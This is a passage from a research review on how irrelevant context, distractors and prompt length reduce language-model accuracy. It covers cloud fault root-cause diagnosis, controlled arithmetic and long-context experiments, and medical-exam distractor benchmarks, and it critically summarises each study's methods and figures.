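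In one incident, the faulty component was IG02. The model traced the chain of calls upward and identified the web servers at the top as the likely fault, but then answered Tomcat01, citing high Java memory use and repeated memory-clearing logs, which are both routine on that server. The web servers weren't at fault either, so the model would have failed even if it had followed its own analysis. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the analysis was right, so the 68% measures only inconsistency and can't show how many correct answers were lost.

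Other models also favor large anomalies. FoundRoot, a 14-billion-parameter model trained for root cause analysis, chose the component with the most anomalous metrics in 72% of cases. It was right in 83% of incidents where that component was the cause and in none of the others. In *EviRCA*, when two larger models failed on single faults, they chose a downstream component with a stronger anomaly over the true cause in 35% of cases, while the true cause was missing from their evidence in only 22.5%.

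Gopal and Krishnan audited 70 faults from the online shop and found abnormal readings for the faulty component in 69 of them. Their system named the wrong component 37 times, and the audit attributed 36 of these errors to faulty reasoning. But the auditing model had the right answer, so the evidence may have seemed clearer than it would to a reader without it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) likewise describes agents that retrieve useful evidence and then misread it or give it too little weight, but does not estimate how often this happens.

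### Stating how often each signal fires

The first remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to put the missing history into the prompt. For each metric or log signal, they compute the share of fault-free windows in which it sets off an alert:

r(s) = (fault-free windows where s fires) / (all fault-free windows).

This method, called the Expected Outlier Baseline, requires the times of past incidents so that the profile can exclude them, but it does not require their causes.

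The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate each metric's mean and standard deviation from all the fault-free windows instead of the last few minutes.
2. Count how often each metric and each type of log line fires in those windows.
3. When an incident occurs, write that frequency beside each alert, in a form such as "fires in 0.39% of normal windows", together with the time a metric first became abnormal.
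4. List the components in order of their rarest metric alert, and use the largest anomaly score only to break ties.

For traces, the prompt gives each service's average response time as a multiple of its normal value, rather than a frequency, and marks when that average first exceeded three times normal.

On the bank's incidents, the component at the top of the new list was the true cause about two thirds of the time. But a program that always returned the top component fully solved only 7.1% of the bank's cases, because most queries also require the type of fault or the time.

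This kind of information seems to help less once the model has decided. Gopal and Krishnan screened their system's answers afterwards, rejecting any based on signals that had been just as abnormal in one or two earlier windows. The gain was at most 2.56 percentage points, even though part of the screening process had access to the correct answers for previous incidents. The screening may also have helped so little because two earlier windows are a very short history.

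### Training on the point where decisions diverge

The other remedy changes the model. Qwen3-4B already examined several candidates in every record, so Lee and colleagues trained only what came after that step in its reasoning.

For each training incident from OpenRCA, the model writes 32 diagnoses. The researchers cut each diagnosis off at 30%, 45% and 60% of its length, and a reviewing model discards beginnings that have already settled on an answer or contain invented content. From each remaining beginning, the small model writes 16 continuations. If some reach the right answer and others don't, the beginning is a "decision fork", and each pairing of a right and a wrong continuation becomes a training example. Both continuations start from the same evidence and initial analysis, so the example isolates the decision.

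When an incident is so hard that no continuation is right, the researchers add a hint about where or when to look, and give the correct answer only if the hint fails. They then pair the successful continuation with a wrong one and remove the hint from the training example. In a third set of pairs, the preferred answer gets more of the requested elements right. The reviewing model checks each preferred continuation twice against the original prompt, and rejects any that misread a value or attribute one component's signal to another.

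Training uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model by comparing better and worse responses to the same input. With x as the prompt and shared beginning, y⁺ the better continuation and y⁻ the worse one, the loss for each pair is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a continuation, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the better continuation becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The shared beginning only sets the context, so the model gets no direct reward for reproducing it.

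### Results of the two remedies

The table shows the percentage of held-out incidents for which each system got every requested element right. AIOps 2025 is a separate collection of faults injected into the same kind of online shop as Market.

| System | Telecom | Bank | Market | AIOps 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, OpsAgent's prompt | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| OpsAgent, 14 billion parameters | 30.0 | 18.5 | 11.9 | – |
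| Qwen3-4B, both remedies | 39.3 | 48.7 | 11.9 | 21.1 |

The new system scored 48.7% on Bank against OpsAgent's 18.5%, a lead of about 17 of the 56 test incidents. On Telecom, the lead was only about two of 21. Market remained hard partly because 27 of its 60 test queries involve two faults at once, and the new system solved just 9.7% of those.

Across the three OpenRCA systems, the untrained Qwen3-4B averaged about 4% with the old prompt and 20% with the new one. Training raised this to 33%. The new prompt and the training produced roughly equal gains, and neither alone would have reached 33%. The untrained Qwen3-14B averaged 26% with the new prompt, so training the 4B model improved the score more than switching to a model over three times its size.

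Lee and colleagues also added the training pairs one kind at a time. On Bank, the model reached 33.0% with decision forks alone, 47.1% after they added the pairs made with hints, and 48.7% after they also added the partial-credit pairs. The hints mattered most on Bank because decision forks can only make the model more consistent on incidents it sometimes gets right.

The ablations don't separate the effects of the new prompt's parts. The prompt includes better estimates of what is normal, the frequencies, a new order of candidates and the time each anomaly began. Any of these could account for much of the rise from 4% to 20%. The better estimates remove many false alarms before the model sees them, and the new order could help even a model that ignored the frequencies and favoured whatever came first. Simple controls would be to shuffle the candidates but keep the frequencies, or to delete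 the frequencies but keep the order.

*EviRCA* provides some independent support for using a longer baseline. It compares each metric with its own behaviour over the full day and solved 47.8–52.2% of all 136 Bank cases, using two larger models without special training. Its tools and test cases differ from those of Lee and colleagues, so the similar scores do not show that the two methods are equally good.

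The trained model also worked on systems it had never seen, with frequencies measured separately for each one. After training on Bank alone, it solved more cases than FoundRoot on three other collections. On GAIA, where only the faulty component had to be identified, FoundRoot scored 88.6% to the trained model's 68.6%.

### Distraction or badly prepared input?

Much of the harm on the bank's incidents came from how the evidence was prepared. It left out how often each alert fires, and a model could not recover that by reading more carefully. As the opening section reported, two frontier models given prompts of this kind got little more than one case in ten right.

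The model still caused part of the problem. A reader who knows Java could guess, even without the figures, that memory rises and falls and that "Allocation Failure" is routine. The model also misread the prompt when it attributed to Tomcat01 a signal listed under IG01. If preparation had been the whole problem, training on the corrected prompt should not have raised the average from 20% to 33%.

These results don't isolate the effect of distraction, because the new prompt both removed false alarms and changed the evidence. A stricter test would delete only the alerts that fire in, for example, more than 80% of fault-free windows, and leave every other line unchanged.

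The study's experiment with worked examples is a cleaner case of distraction. Lee and colleagues added a correct, step-by-step diagnosis of another incident to the old prompt, leaving all the original evidence in place. When the other incident had a different cause, the share of correct first answers fell from 16% to 9%, and 44% of the answers repeated the component named in the example. When the two incidents had the same cause, accuracy rose to 56%, but hiding the component names reduced it to 21%. Most of the benefit therefore came from copying the name, which lowered accuracy when the name was wrong.

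### Why rarity is not proof of the cause

A real fault produces symptoms that are as rare as the fault itself. In one AIOps 2025 incident, the cause was a machine running short of memory, with an anomaly score of only 3.5. The new prompt listed it second, below a copy of the checkout service that had a response-time score of 362 and abnormal request counts that had never occurred in a fault-free window. Two equally rare error messages from Frontend each recorded a failed call to another service.

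Before training, Qwen3-4B mentioned the machine in seven of eight attempts but chose it in only one. In the attempt the study describes, the model chose Frontend because of its rare error messages, although Frontend's response time was below normal. After training, the model chose the machine all eight times, even though it was neither first on the list nor the component with the largest score. This is a single incident, but it suggests that training taught the model to do more than pick the top candidate.

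Some rare alerts are coincidences. In a system with 2,000 signals that each fire in 0.3% of fault-free windows, an ordinary window will contain about six such alerts. Even with the full history, the bank's incidents averaged 53.6 abnormal metrics each.

A short history makes common signals look rare. When Lee and colleagues cut the bank's profile from 211 hours to 1.7, it contained only ten fault-free windows, and accuracy fell by 29.1 percentage points. The share of abnormal metrics listed as never firing without a fault rose from 0.5% to 27.7%. Such a rise is expected by chance, since a signal that fires in 5% of windows has a 60% chance of not firing in any of ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With about half a day of history, the average accuracy loss across the three systems was 3.4 points or less.

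Writing the frequency as a count might guard against this error. "0 of 10 windows" and "0 of 1,269 windows" are both 0%, but at the 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as 26% in the first case and only about 0.2% in the second. Counts may also be easier to use. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that language models, like people, neglect base rates less when a problem states them as natural frequencies, such as 8 women in 1,000. Lee and colleagues used percentages and did not test counts.

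Common log lines can also matter when they appear unusually often. The frequency given for a log line reflects whether it appeared in a window, but not how many times. A server that is running out of memory may write the usual memory-clearing message hundreds of times instead of a few, and the prompt would still describe that message as routine. The prompt includes the number of lines, but not the normal number to compare it with. *EviRCA* compares how often each kind of log line occurs with its rate over the day, and treats a burst of memory-clearing messages as a sign of memory exhaustion.

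## Irrelevant content and sheer length as separate causes of error

The bank's routine alerts gave the model misleading content and also lengthened its prompt. To separate these effects, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed. This is difficult with telemetry because nobody can be sure that a given line is irrelevant. The best-controlled experiments therefore come from outside diagnosis, in arithmetic and reading comprehension, where whoever writes the problem knows which sentences bear on the answer.

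### Two findings from 2023

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to school arithmetic problems, as if a question about the price of Maria's apples also mentioned her brother's shoe size. Accuracy fell dramatically, but it fell less when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, or when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The distractor was a single sentence, so the added length is very unlikely to have caused the drop.

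In the same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported a position effect they called "lost in the middle". Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) write in *The First Drop of Ink* that models favour information at the start and end of a long input and neglect the middle. This complicates any experiment that adds or removes text, because the change usually also shifts the evidence's position in the input. For example, when Riddell and colleagues deleted the trace alerts, any metric or log alert listed after them moved closer to the start.

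### More distractors and more reasoning steps

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied both the number of distractors and the number of steps in the solution. A program generated each problem as a graph in which each node is a quantity and each link is a calculation. In one problem, the model has to find the number of meat markets on an arts campus. The campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion Market than the campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the park has Zion Markets. A distractor is a sentence of the same form that the solution never uses, such as one giving the number of supermarkets on the engineering campus. Adding distractors doesn't change the correct path.

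Each setting had 100 problems, with 1 to 15 distractor sentences and 2 to 5 steps, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. On five-step problems, going from 1 distractor to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. The share of correct final answers fell less. Fifteen distractors add only a few hundred tokens, a tiny part of either model's context window, so their content must have caused the drop.

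Distractors did more harm as the number of steps grew. Yang and colleagues fitted the error rate to a power of the number of distractors, and the exponent for Grok-3-Beta was about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. The second exponent can't describe the scores above, because it implies that going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8. Grok-3-Beta was already wrong 57% of the time with one, so its error rate would rise above 100%. The direction of the trend is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

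### Adding length without adding content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, instead added filler with as little content as possible. They split each problem into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and the filler between them. Given the lost-in-the-middle effect, evidence in a single block at the very start is about as easy to find as it can be. The four tasks were adding up three of 50 listed variables, school arithmetic (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval). The main tests used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

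To check that the models could still find the evidence, the team reran the problems and asked them to recite the evidence and question word for word, counting any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays in the gap, Llama recited 97.0% of the exam questions perfectly, the same as with no filler, but its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral recited 99% of the variable problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%.

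The abstract gives the losses as 13.9% to 85%, but the detailed results for 30,000 tokens of essays show losses of 12.3 to 85 percentage points. Retrieval was not perfect in every case, despite the paper's title. Llama's 85-point loss on the sums came with a 17-point drop in recitation, and Mistral's recitation of exam questions fell by 28.9 points. Llama's results on the exam questions and Mistral's on the sums are the cleanest evidence of losses not caused by poorer retrieval.

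Essays still have content that could distract a model, so the team also tried emptier filler. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind.

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays in the gap | Spaces in the gap | Masked filler in the gap | Spaces before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | about 96% | 85 | 48 | 50 | 20 |
| GSM8K | about 87% | 12 | 7 | 20 | 7 |
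| MMLU | about 63% | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| HumanEval | about 57% | 48 | 32 | 50 | 18 |

Masking stops the model from attending to the filler, so it works from the same text as in the short version, except that the question comes 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Llama lost at least as much with masking as with spaces, so distance alone can do harm. In the last column, the spaces came first and the evidence stood directly before the question. The losses on sums and programs were much smaller there, which again points to distance, but they didn't disappear. A longer input can therefore hurt even when nothing separates the evidence from the question.

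In one simple example, the prompt gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and the model correctly answers that x3 is 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model restates the three equations and works out that x2 is 100, but then concludes that it can't find x3 because it doesn't have the value of x2.

The recitation test shows that a model can copy out the evidence when asked, but not that it used the evidence while solving the problem. Most of the lost accuracy was recovered when the model first recited the relevant part of the prompt and then solved the problem from that recitation in a fresh prompt. This method raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K problems from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays.

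Some of the losses may be random variation or an effect of unusual input. The team ran each experiment only once, and Llama's loss on the sums with masked filler was 70 points at 26,250 tokens but 50 at 30,000. Tens of thousands of spaces in a row are also unlike most training text.

Two commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces in the gap, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums and between 1 and 7 points on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The figures for Claude are unreliable because the rows for two tasks are identical. The commercial models sometimes refused to recite, and Du and colleagues did not test recitation on them, so retrieval failures could explain part of the models' losses.

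### Misleading passages at a fixed length

Gao and colleagues varied content and length in the same experiment. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer, shuffled among passages without it. The other passages were copies of a few harmless sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue"), random Wikipedia passages, or Wikipedia passages on the question's topic retrieved by a search program. A language model screened the on-topic passages to make sure none contained the answer. The table shows how many questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly out of 200 from the Natural Questions dataset.

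| Filler | 4,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless sentences | 89.0% | 87.0% |
| Random passages | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| On-topic passages | 82.5% | 62.0% |

Lengthening the prompt with harmless filler lowered accuracy by 2 points, and on-topic passages in a short prompt lowered it by 6.5 points. Together they lowered it by 27 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects. A second run with only on-topic passages gave 85.0% and 62.5%, so chance could explain a difference of two or three points, but not one of 27. The effect of length therefore depends on what the extra text contains, so length does not account for a fixed share of the errors.

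At 128,000 tokens, replacing a tenth of the harmless filler with misleading on-topic passages lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 72.5%. This was more than half of the drop from replacing all the filler.

The team also tested whether removing misleading, on-topic filler helps more than removing random filler. It started with 131,000-token prompts whose filler was 80% on-topic and 20% random, and removed on-topic passages in stages. It then removed random passages from prompts with the reverse proportions. Accuracy rose about equally in both cases until the prompts were down to 47,000 tokens, so that gain came from shortening the prompts rather than from which passages were removed. At 27,000 tokens, only 3% of the filler in the first kind of prompt was still on-topic, and accuracy was consistently higher than with the second kind.

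Riddell's view that selection matters more than length fits only the last stage of Gao and colleagues' experiment, when nearly all the misleading material had been removed. Riddell's team likewise removed one kind of misleading material completely by deleting every trace alert. If they had deleted only half of the trace alerts, any gain might have come mostly from the shorter prompt.

### Unrelated text and shorter reasoning

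Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and extra text can also cause errors by affecting that reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five such models on the same problems with and without 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front, labelled as old data. The instructions were also the same in both conditions, and the problem and instructions always came last. The table shows the results on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

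| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

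All five models reasoned less and solved fewer problems. Among 30 problems examined more closely, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the effect ranged from no change for Gemini (89.6%) to a drop from 78.3% to 57.6% for gpt-oss-120b.

The subject of the extra text made little difference. When lemmas and proofs from olympiad mathematics replaced Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and Qwen3.5-27B 68.0%, almost the same as before. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, just a few hundred tokens of extra text were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%.

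The models did not seem to misinterpret the task. The chains of reasoning that the team read mentioned the plays only briefly, if at all. The reasoning was shorter mostly because the models did less checking. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B, an older model, reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens instead of 797, but its reasoning after that point shrank by 36%.

Rodionov and colleagues held the earlier reasoning fixed to rule out the possibility that it had left less to check. They took finished reasoning chains, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B write the next 64 with different amounts of Shakespeare in front. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of the plays. The plays also made the model more confident. It gave its highest confidence rating to 62% of one set of partial solutions without the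 plays and to 90% of the same set with them.

Shorter reasoning explains only part of the lost accuracy. The team took the reasoning that Gemma had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, which was right 67.0% of the time, and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." This raised accuracy only to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt, but to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% that Gemma scores on the problems alone. The team also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples with irrelevant text until the plays no longer shortened its reasoning much, but its accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Irrelevant text thus seems to make checks less frequent and less effective.

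Text that resembles the question can instead make models reason for longer. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that studied the bank's alerts) added random documents, unrelated chat histories or specially written lookalike text to the same questions. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more reasoning tokens the models used and the less accurate they became. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the increase seems to come from the resemblance. Since accuracy can fall when reasoning gets either shorter or longer, the number of reasoning tokens alone isn't enough to tell whether a model is distracted.

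Lee, Jo and colleagues found losses that varied widely by task and model. On MultihopRAG, a set of questions that require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% with no distractor, 81% with a random document and 33% with lookalike text. On competition mathematics, its score fell by less than 5 points with lookalike text. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on MultihopRAG with random documents, falling from 70% to 41%. The team filtered out distractors that helped to answer a question, but lookalike text can still contain a believable falsehood, so misinformation rather than distraction may explain part of the drop to 33%.

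### Looking up one fact and combining several

Extra text barely lowers accuracy on some tasks. Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain (2026), in *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation*, put up to 15,000 words of irrelevant text before 200 general-knowledge questions. At 15,000 words, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98%, which is one more wrong answer. The model could already answer nearly all of the questions without using anything in the added text.

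*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) also found that models could still recall simple facts in long conversations. The models were given 12 facts to remember at the start of a conversation of up to 200 turns, with hundreds of words of unrelated text in each turn. They remembered the facts far better than expected. But they often had to summarise the conversation so far, which repeated the facts in the recent text, so this was a weak test of memory.

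Adding unrelated text lowers accuracy more on questions that require combining facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SQuAD, a question set where the answer is in a single passage, with HotpotQA, where the reader has to connect at least two. They kept up to 256 tokens of text containing the answer and put unrelated passages in front until the total reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The evidence stayed next to the question, so its position did not change much. As the input grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA.

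According to the abstract, the loss on HotpotQA was "nearly twice" as large, but these figures put it at about four times as large. The design may also exaggerate the contrast. A block of 256 tokens around the answer will often miss the other passage that a HotpotQA question depends on. The model then has to guess part of the connection at every length, and unrelated passages could easily make those guesses worse.

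Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast while keeping the evidence intact. When they increased the harmless sentences from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 2 points on Natural Questions but by 16.5 points on HotpotQA (from 86.5% to 70.0%).

It also matters how far apart the facts are. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, collected 6,550 questions about real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and located the evidence for each. If a text has L tokens, of which S are evidence, and the stretch from the first piece of evidence to the last is H tokens long, the dispersion is

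(H − S) / (L − S).

Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between pieces of evidence. Suppose a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant blocks of 500 tokens each, one starting at token 10,000 and the other at token 90,000. The distance from the start of the first block to the end of the second, H, is 80,500 tokens, of which 79,500 are irrelevant. The dispersion is therefore 79,500/99,000, or about 0.8. It would be 0 if the two blocks were adjacent.

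The team tested four models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scores were much lower on longer texts when the evidence was dispersed, but fairly stable across lengths when it was all in one place. Scores were also lower on questions that required more dependent steps. They were 1.6 points lower at the 75th percentile for number of steps than at the 25th, about the same as the difference for length. These are associations across different questions. The team did not vary the location of the evidence within the same question, so questions with dispersed evidence may be harder for other reasons.

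The effect of length is less clear for very long inputs. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over real-world graphs in long inputs, compared prompts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, though the 11-point fall may still be real. Because the shortest prompt already had 200,000 tokens, the comparison can't show how much accuracy the models had lost by then. Changing the type of filler made no clear difference.

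### When nobody knows what is relevant

All the controlled experiments depend on someone knowing in advance which text is irrelevant. In an arithmetic problem, the question states the quantity to find, so a reader can work backwards from it and ignore the rest. A request to find the cause of an incident gives no such target, so whether a database alert matters depends on whether the database is at fault, which the model has to work out. Medical cases fall in between, because an experimenter can add a detail to a patient's history that is plainly irrelevant to the illness.

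Some text also helps without containing the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia was added before the prompt, the model favoured "Spanish". Similarly, an engineer can use a slow response at Frontend to work out which chain of calls to follow, even though it doesn't identify the fault in Shipping. A filter that kept only direct evidence of the cause would remove that clue.

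Diagnosis has several of the features that made extra text most harmful in these experiments. Trace alerts are more like the on-topic Wikipedia passages than the Shakespeare text, and routine alerts have the same format as decisive ones. The evidence is also scattered across components, and reaching the answer takes several steps.

The losses probably won't be the same size in cloud fault diagnosis. Llama answered 89% of the Natural Questions correctly in a short prompt, while the models that diagnosed cloud faults started from much lower scores and so had fewer correct answers to lose.

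The trace study did not include a control that replaced the trace alerts with neutral lines of the same length, but the experiments suggest how it would turn out. If diagnosis is like looking up a single fact, accuracy should rise almost as much as it did when the team deleted the alerts. If it is more like HotpotQA, where even harmless filler hurt the model, part of the loss should remain.

The effect of telemetry on reasoning effort is harder to predict, because telemetry is long, which would tend to shorten the reasoning, but also looks like evidence, which would tend to lengthen it. Researchers could measure this by running the same incidents with and without each input type and counting the reasoning tokens before and after the model names its first suspected cause. A drop only in the tokens after that point would suggest that the extra input had suppressed checking, as the Shakespeare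 text did.

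## Irrelevant details in medical cases

A patient's zodiac sign has no bearing on the diagnosis, so a doctor would ignore it. An experimenter can test a model for distraction by adding a sentence about the patient's sign to medical cases and counting how many diagnoses change.

### Distractors made from wrong answers

In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models. They built a benchmark called MedDistractQA by adding a distracting sentence to each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

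The team created each distractor by picking a medical term from one of the wrong answers and asking GPT-4o for a natural-sounding sentence that used the term but had no clinical value. In one version of the benchmark, the term has a non-medical meaning, as when the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. In the other, the term describes another person's or animal's illness, as when an aunt's fish had a heart attack.

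In one question, a six-year-old boy has red urine and has had pain when urinating for two days, and the model must choose the kind of virus that would explain it. The likely cause is an adenovirus, which has double-stranded DNA. One wrong answer is a virus with single-stranded DNA, so in the added sentence, the patient jokes that a mystery novel's plot is as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o chose that answer and its response cited the joke as "a direct clue", even though it also noted that the virus it identified doesn't usually infect the urinary tract.

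The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Models | Non-medical meaning | Someone else's illness |
|---|---|---|
| 18 general open-weight models | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 3 medical open-weight models | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 8 proprietary models | 3.8 | 3.7 |

The worst-affected model lost 17.9 points and the least affected lost 1.3. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less, and proprietary models built for reasoning, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost the least. Diagnosis questions, which make up only part of MedQA, were among the worst affected, with an average loss of 10.1 points.

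These losses may overstate the problem in a clinic. Exam writers rarely include a detail for no reason, and GPT-4o's mention of a clue suggests that it relied on this convention. Each distractor pointed to a particular wrong answer, which chance remarks in a consultation would seldom do. A relative's illness is also sometimes real evidence, because some diseases run in families.

*Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025), by the same group, applied the method to 2,904 practice questions for the neurosurgery board exam. All 28 models lost accuracy. Proprietary models lost 1.4% to 6.7%, and general open-weight models lost 5.6% to 20.4%. Six models passed on the original questions, and one of those six failed with the distractors added.

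### Retrieval, medical training and warnings

Vishwanath and colleagues also looked at three common ways of improving a model's answers. The first, retrieval-augmented generation, uses a search program to find relevant text and add it to the prompt. For each question, the program chose the most similar paragraph from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook. Most models became less accurate, with changes in accuracy ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9.

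The paper's abstract presents this as a failed remedy for distraction, but the team added the paragraphs only to the original questions, which had no distractors. The experiment therefore shows that a textbook paragraph can itself distract a model. It did not test whether the right paragraph would help a model ignore distractors.

The second was medical fine-tuning, or further training on medical material. The medical models resisted distractors no better than the general open-weight ones, but there were only three of them, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Of two medical versions of Llama-3-8B, Meerkat lost significantly less accuracy than the original model, while UltraMedical did not. Whether medical training helps may therefore depend on how it is done.

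Finally, the team told the models to ignore irrelevant information, but this had no significant effect. A similar instruction had helped with Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems, though there the question shows which quantities matter.

### Everyday details and open answers

*Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, tested models on 512 diagnostic cases from MedQA. Each model named the disease in its own words, without answer options that an irrelevant detail could point to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten sentences per case about the patient's hobbies, work or home life, and the team inserted them at random points between the original sentences. A clinician checked 51 of the cases and judged every added sentence irrelevant to the diagnosis.

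The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Original case | With ten irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0 | 28.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0 | 57.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9 | 79.4 |

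All nine models lost accuracy, but the last three drops in the table were not statistically significant. The published p-values match a test on 1,536 answers, which treats three runs on the same case as three separate cases and so overstates the evidence. But the test also ignored the pairing of each altered case with its original, which makes real differences harder to detect.

In one case, a model treated an irrelevant detail as evidence for the wrong diagnosis. A 61-year-old man has failing kidneys and mottled purple skin on his feet two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart and placed a stent. The procedure had dislodged cholesterol from an artery wall, and the fragments had blocked smaller vessels. A sentence added to the case mentions his new granite countertops. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that granite contains silica and that silica exposure is a risk factor for scleroderma,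 an autoimmune disease, and it diagnosed a kidney crisis caused by scleroderma. The larger gpt-oss-120b also considered the countertops but dismissed them and found the right cause.

Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral showed that the content of the added sentences lowered accuracy. Replacing every added character with a blank space left Llama's accuracy at 39.0%, the same as on the original cases. Du and colleagues did find that blank spaces worsened performance, but they used tens of thousands of them. One irrelevant sentence reduced Llama's accuracy to 35.4%. Five reduced it to 29.2%, and ten had about the same effect.

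Both models scored higher when all ten irrelevant sentences were in one block than when they were scattered through the case. Llama scored 32.9% rather than 29.5%, and Mixtral 36.9% rather than 34.9%. A block of chat about boats and kitchens may be easier to recognise as irrelevant, or scattered sentences may make it harder to connect the symptoms they separate.

### Typos, white space and emotional language

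A patient's message can also be distracting without containing extra facts. In the MIT study *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues changed the style and formatting of medical text while trying to preserve its clinical meaning. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Their main experiment concerned treatment advice, not diagnosis.

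For that experiment, the team used questions from cancer patients and from Reddit users. They changed the questions in nine ways, including adding typos, extra white space, and anxious or dramatic language, and altering or removing references to the patient's gender. Another model then read each answer and recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get something further, such as a lab test.

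On average, the altered messages changed the advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often than resubmitting the original did. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. The 7.3-point average includes changes in both directions. The shift towards managing at home averaged 4.6 points, and the shift towards wrongly advising it, based on clinicians' judgements, was 4.1 points. MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, nonetheless described the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients manage at home.

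Gourabathina and colleagues tested diagnosis separately, on 1,333 cases from licensing exams and dermatology. Clinicians had written these cases, so the researchers left out the anxious and dramatic language and applied only the other seven changes. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the model read a written case and 7.6 points when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns, although the researchers write that conversation made the problem worse.

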